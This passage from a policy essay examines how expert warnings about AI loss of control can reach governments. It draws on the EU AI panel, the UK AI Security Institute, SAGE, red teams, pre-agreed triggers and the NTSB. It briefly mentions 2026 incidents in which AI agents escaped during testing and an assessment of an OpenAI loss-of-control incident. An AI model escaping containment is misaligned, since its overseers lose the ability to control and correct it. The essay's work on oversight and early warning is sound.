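The majority rule protects developers from an alarm raised by a few enthusiasts. It also means that if only five members understand some biological risk, they have to persuade 26 others. A request for company documents, by contrast, needs the support of only 20 members. Pay is another small obstacle, because members are paid for tasks the AI Office has requested, which seems to exclude alerts they prepare on their own initiative. The AI Office also helps run the panel's secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure, so the panel depends a good deal on the goodwill of the body it is supposed to alert.

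Even a well-founded alert might not lead to action. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that would evaluate a model had 36 staff in July. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts the testing of unreleased models outside the AI Office's authority. If they are right, the law doesn't cover the stage at which the agents escaped. According to an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

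### Publishing the advice

In early 2020 British ministers often said they were following the science on Covid-19, but the public could see little of it. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) met in private, and the government did not name its members. Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser, responded by setting up a rival group called Independent SAGE. The government published the names of most SAGE participants on 4 May and the minutes of its meetings on 29 May.

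Publishing SAGE's advice mattered most that autumn. On 21 September 2020 SAGE advised ministers to consider several restrictions, including a "circuit breaker" (a short national lockdown to bring infections down). Boris Johnson, then prime minister, announced milder measures the next day, such as closing pubs at 10pm. The minutes of SAGE's meeting came out on the evening of 12 October, a few hours after Johnson had announced a system of local restrictions. Keir Starmer, the opposition leader, called for a circuit breaker the following day and cited SAGE. On 31 October Johnson announced a four-week lockdown for England.

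It's hard to say how much the minutes contributed. They let the opposition and the press ask why ministers had rejected a specific piece of advice while there was still time to take it. But hospital admissions rose steeply in those weeks and might have forced a lockdown anyway. The minutes were also three weeks old when they appeared, and the epidemic was doubling every week or two. They mostly recorded what the group had agreed, without naming who said what, so readers could learn little about any disagreement. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, in November 2025, recommended that governments routinely publish technical advice during an emergency.

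### Would a law make AISI independent?

No law established AISI, so ministers can change its remit, budget or leaders. In January 2025, the government said it intended to make AISI a statutory body, meaning one created by Parliament, and promised to consult on legislation. The House of Lords Library found that no bill had appeared by the start of 2026, and the plan made no visible progress in the next eleven months. When AISI posted the letter from de Zoete and Burnikell on its website, the page's footer still described the institute as part of the technology department, which ministers had abolished.

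The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts Britain's public finances, is a useful precedent. A 2011 law gives it complete discretion over how it does its work and a right to the government information it needs, so the chancellor can't edit its forecasts. But in September 2022, the new chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without a forecast. The OBR had prepared a draft and offered to update it, but he didn't accept. Investors sold government bonds, the Bank of England had to intervene, and Kwarteng lost his job within weeks.

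The OBR's legal independence protected what it wrote but didn't require Kwarteng to request an assessment. Parliament dealt with this in 2024 by requiring the OBR to assess any very large tax or spending measure, even if the Treasury doesn't ask it to.

A law for AISI would need similar detail. The institute depends on companies to supply their models, and Anthropic reportedly withheld one in 2026. If a statute guaranteed AISI's independence but not its access to models, the institute would be free to report its findings but could be unable to run the tests. One argument for keeping the current arrangement is that companies might share less with a body that had legal powers over them. Informal cooperation let AISI test Mythos before most people could use it. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

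### Dissent from the inside

Some organisations give staff a protected way to disagree. Since 1971, employees of the US State Department have been able to use its Dissent Channel to send messages to the Secretary of State's policy planners, who must give a substantive reply. The rules forbid managers from punishing anyone for using the channel.

On 13 July 2021, 23 staff at the American embassy in Kabul used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after US troops left, and to urge a faster evacuation. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, read the message and replied. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August. The channel worked, since it carried a warning from junior staff to a cabinet member within days. But President Joe Biden had already decided to withdraw, and officials said they were already preparing some of the steps the message recommended.

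The promise of protection has not always been reliable. In 1971 Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dacca, forwarded his staff's dissent against their government's silence over mass killings by Pakistan's army. The White House had him recalled and kept its policy. In 2017, when about a thousand employees signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, his press secretary said they should "get with the program or they can go".

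An organisation can instead assign someone to disagree. This is less risky for the dissenter, but it may also do less good. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) compared discussion groups that included someone who really held a minority view with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. People produced more and better solutions with the real dissenter than with any of three versions of the devil's advocate. In a related experiment, the devil's advocate tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed.

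Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2002) found something similar with about 200 employees and managers. Groups whose members actually disagreed at the start searched for information more even-handedly, and assigning a devil's advocate was less effective. One likely reason is that people can treat a devil's advocate's objections as part of the role. These experiments measured how people thought and searched for information over an hour or so, not whether a ministry avoids a disaster.

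After the surprise attack of 1973, Israel's military intelligence service set up a small unit to argue against the prevailing assessment. Israeli media have reported that the head of this unit warned of an attack by Hamas in the weeks before 7 October 2023. If so, the warning came from a unit whose job was to disagree, and commanders were used to hearing it do so. A ministry that wants useful disagreement about AI should probably invite one adviser who thinks the danger is exaggerated and another who is alarmed by it, instead of asking a colleague to argue a view they don't hold.

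### Red teams and the Covid-19 Inquiry

The Covid-19 Inquiry found that narrow questions and groupthink had weakened the advice on pandemics, and its chair, Heather Hallett, called for challenge from outside. One of her ten recommendations, made in July 2024, was to use red teams, groups that look for flaws in a plan or an assessment. Their members would come from outside government and the civil service, and would examine the evidence and advice as well as the policies. She also recommended an independent statutory body to advise on preparing for major emergencies and report on how ready the country was, and a pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published findings.

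The government responded in January 2025. It accepted the case for more outside challenge and for regular exercises, and ran a large one, Exercise Pegasus, that autumn. It did not commit to the statutory body. Ministers can reasonably argue that they should remain responsible for emergencies and that another body would blur that responsibility, but only this body would have had a permanent right to tell the public that the other proposals weren't working.

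Red teams have a mixed record. Before the bin Laden raid, American officials asked a few analysts who hadn't worked on the case to look for other explanations of the evidence, and the analysts found no better one. That was a sensible use of a red team because it tested the case without giving the analysts a veto.

In a $250 million American war game in 2002, by contrast, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the US fleet with small boats and missiles. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do, and the American side won. Van Riper stepped down in protest. Officials have little to fear from a red-team exercise if they choose the team, set its questions and can restart the exercise.

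### Triggers agreed in advance

All these arrangements leave decision-makers free to hesitate once a warning arrives. They could instead decide beforehand how they will respond. American health officials failed to do this in 1976, when Russell Alexander asked what evidence would make them change course on swine flu.

The best evidence comes from disaster relief. In July 2020, the United Nations released $5.2 million almost immediately after a river forecast for Bangladesh passed a threshold it had agreed in advance. Thousands of families received about $53 each before the flood peaked. Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) found that these families were 36% less likely to go a whole day without eating during the flood than similar families who got no money. In Somalia, forecasters warned of famine from late 2010, but there was no agreement to release money in response to their warnings. Donors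 gave most of their help after the UN declared a famine in July 2011, and about 260,000 people died.

A trigger only works if decision-makers can't easily move it. In March 2021 the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and the leaders of the states agreed to bring back Covid-19 restrictions wherever weekly cases stayed above 100 per 100,000 people. When cases reached that level, several states softened the rule, and Brandenburg raised its threshold to 200. In April the German parliament made this "emergency brake" automatic. The people who set a threshold can't foresee everything, so there are sometimes good reasons to move it, but leaders who face an unpopular decision will find such reasons easily.

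The British government commissioned RAND Europe, a research institute, to study how to prepare for a loss of control over AI. In its July 2025 report, summarised by the House of Lords Library, RAND Europe first recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. It also recommended that developers have protocols for escalating incidents and containing them quickly, and that governments consider compulsory reporting and protect whistleblowers.

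An event has to be defined before anyone can set a threshold for it, yet the Cabinet Office's short definition leaves out the passive form. The government has made more progress on response. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) announced a specialist capability for major incidents involving AI agents, but he did not say what kind of incident would oblige anyone to use it.

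A badly chosen trigger would produce too many false alarms. Suppose an AI system is dangerously out of control in one week out of 200, and an alarm goes off in 90% of those weeks but also in 2% of the safe ones. When it sounds, the chance of real danger is

0.005 × 0.9 / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.02) ≈ 18%.

About four alarms in five would be false. If a rule shut down a company's data centres after every alarm, ministers would soon abolish it. It would be better for the first alarm to trigger a cheap response, such as an immediate check by a different team. If this check is as accurate as the alarm and its mistakes are unrelated to the alarm's, a second positive result raises the chance of real danger to about 91%, which could justify a shutdown.

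### Independence or access?

Advisers close to a decision-maker are more likely to be heard, but the decision-maker can also steer them. Burnham took up the letter from AISI's directors with a speed few outside scientists could hope for. The institute has had an even closer link to ministers since September, when Jade Leung became both its vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her two roles should help test results reach policymakers, but they also make it harder for outsiders to tell what AISI found from what the government wanted to do. Burnham's office published the directors' letter, but he could presumably have kept it private if its message had been less welcome.

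Independent SAGE lacked the official group's direct access to Downing Street, but its members could say what they liked, and did so in weekly public briefings. In the summer of 2020 they called for a strategy of almost eliminating the virus, which the government never adopted. The government sometimes ignored the official group too, so direct access doesn't guarantee influence either.

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane and train crashes, doesn't need an ally in the Department of Transportation to get a hearing. The board can't make rules, but the department must answer each of its recommendations in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board began inside the department in 1967. Congress separated the two in 1974, on the grounds that an investigator couldn't do its job properly while attached to the department it might have to criticise.

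The board says that the recipients of its recommendations have adopted more than 80% of them. This probably overstates its influence, since investigators have an incentive to recommend measures that recipients will accept. Expensive recommendations can take decades to be adopted. After a crash in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for automatic systems to prevent train collisions. Congress made them compulsory in 2008, a month after a crash in California had killed 25 people. Still, a duty to reply is a small burden, and the EU could add one to its rules on qualified alerts without giving the panel any power over companies.

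### Secrecy or publication?

Advisers may speak more frankly in private. A policy change at the US Federal Reserve provides a rare natural experiment. Until 1993, most members of the committee that sets interest rates didn't know that the staff kept transcripts of their meetings. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed then agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman, Alan Greenspan. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat (2018) also found more conformity among newer members, but those members came better prepared and discussed a wider range of topics. Hansen and his colleagues thought publication had, on balance, improved the discussion.

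A five-year delay would make a warning about AI useless, but the same research suggests a compromise in which a group argues in private, then promptly publishes its conclusion and its range of views. Secrecy is much easier to defend for details that would help an attacker than for a whole report. In June 2026, the American testing centre halted publication even for models that anyone could download.

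On 21 September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded to that summer's escapes by announcing a public assessment of the OpenAI incident in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel of 40 experts, set up by the UN General Assembly, released the assessment unedited so that world leaders would have it when they met in New York that week. The panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with what AI could do, but did not predict a severe loss of control. It has no power over any company, so it relies almost entirely on publicity.

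The EU's panel questioned OpenAI and Anthropic through the AI Office, which can fine companies that don't answer properly. Its members may learn far more than the UN's experts, but they have signed declarations of confidentiality. Yoshua Bengio sits on both panels, so he could learn something on one that he can't share on the other. The Commission could reduce the harm from this secrecy by publishing the date of each qualified alert, the type of risk and what the AI Office decided, while withholding the model's name and the technical evidence.
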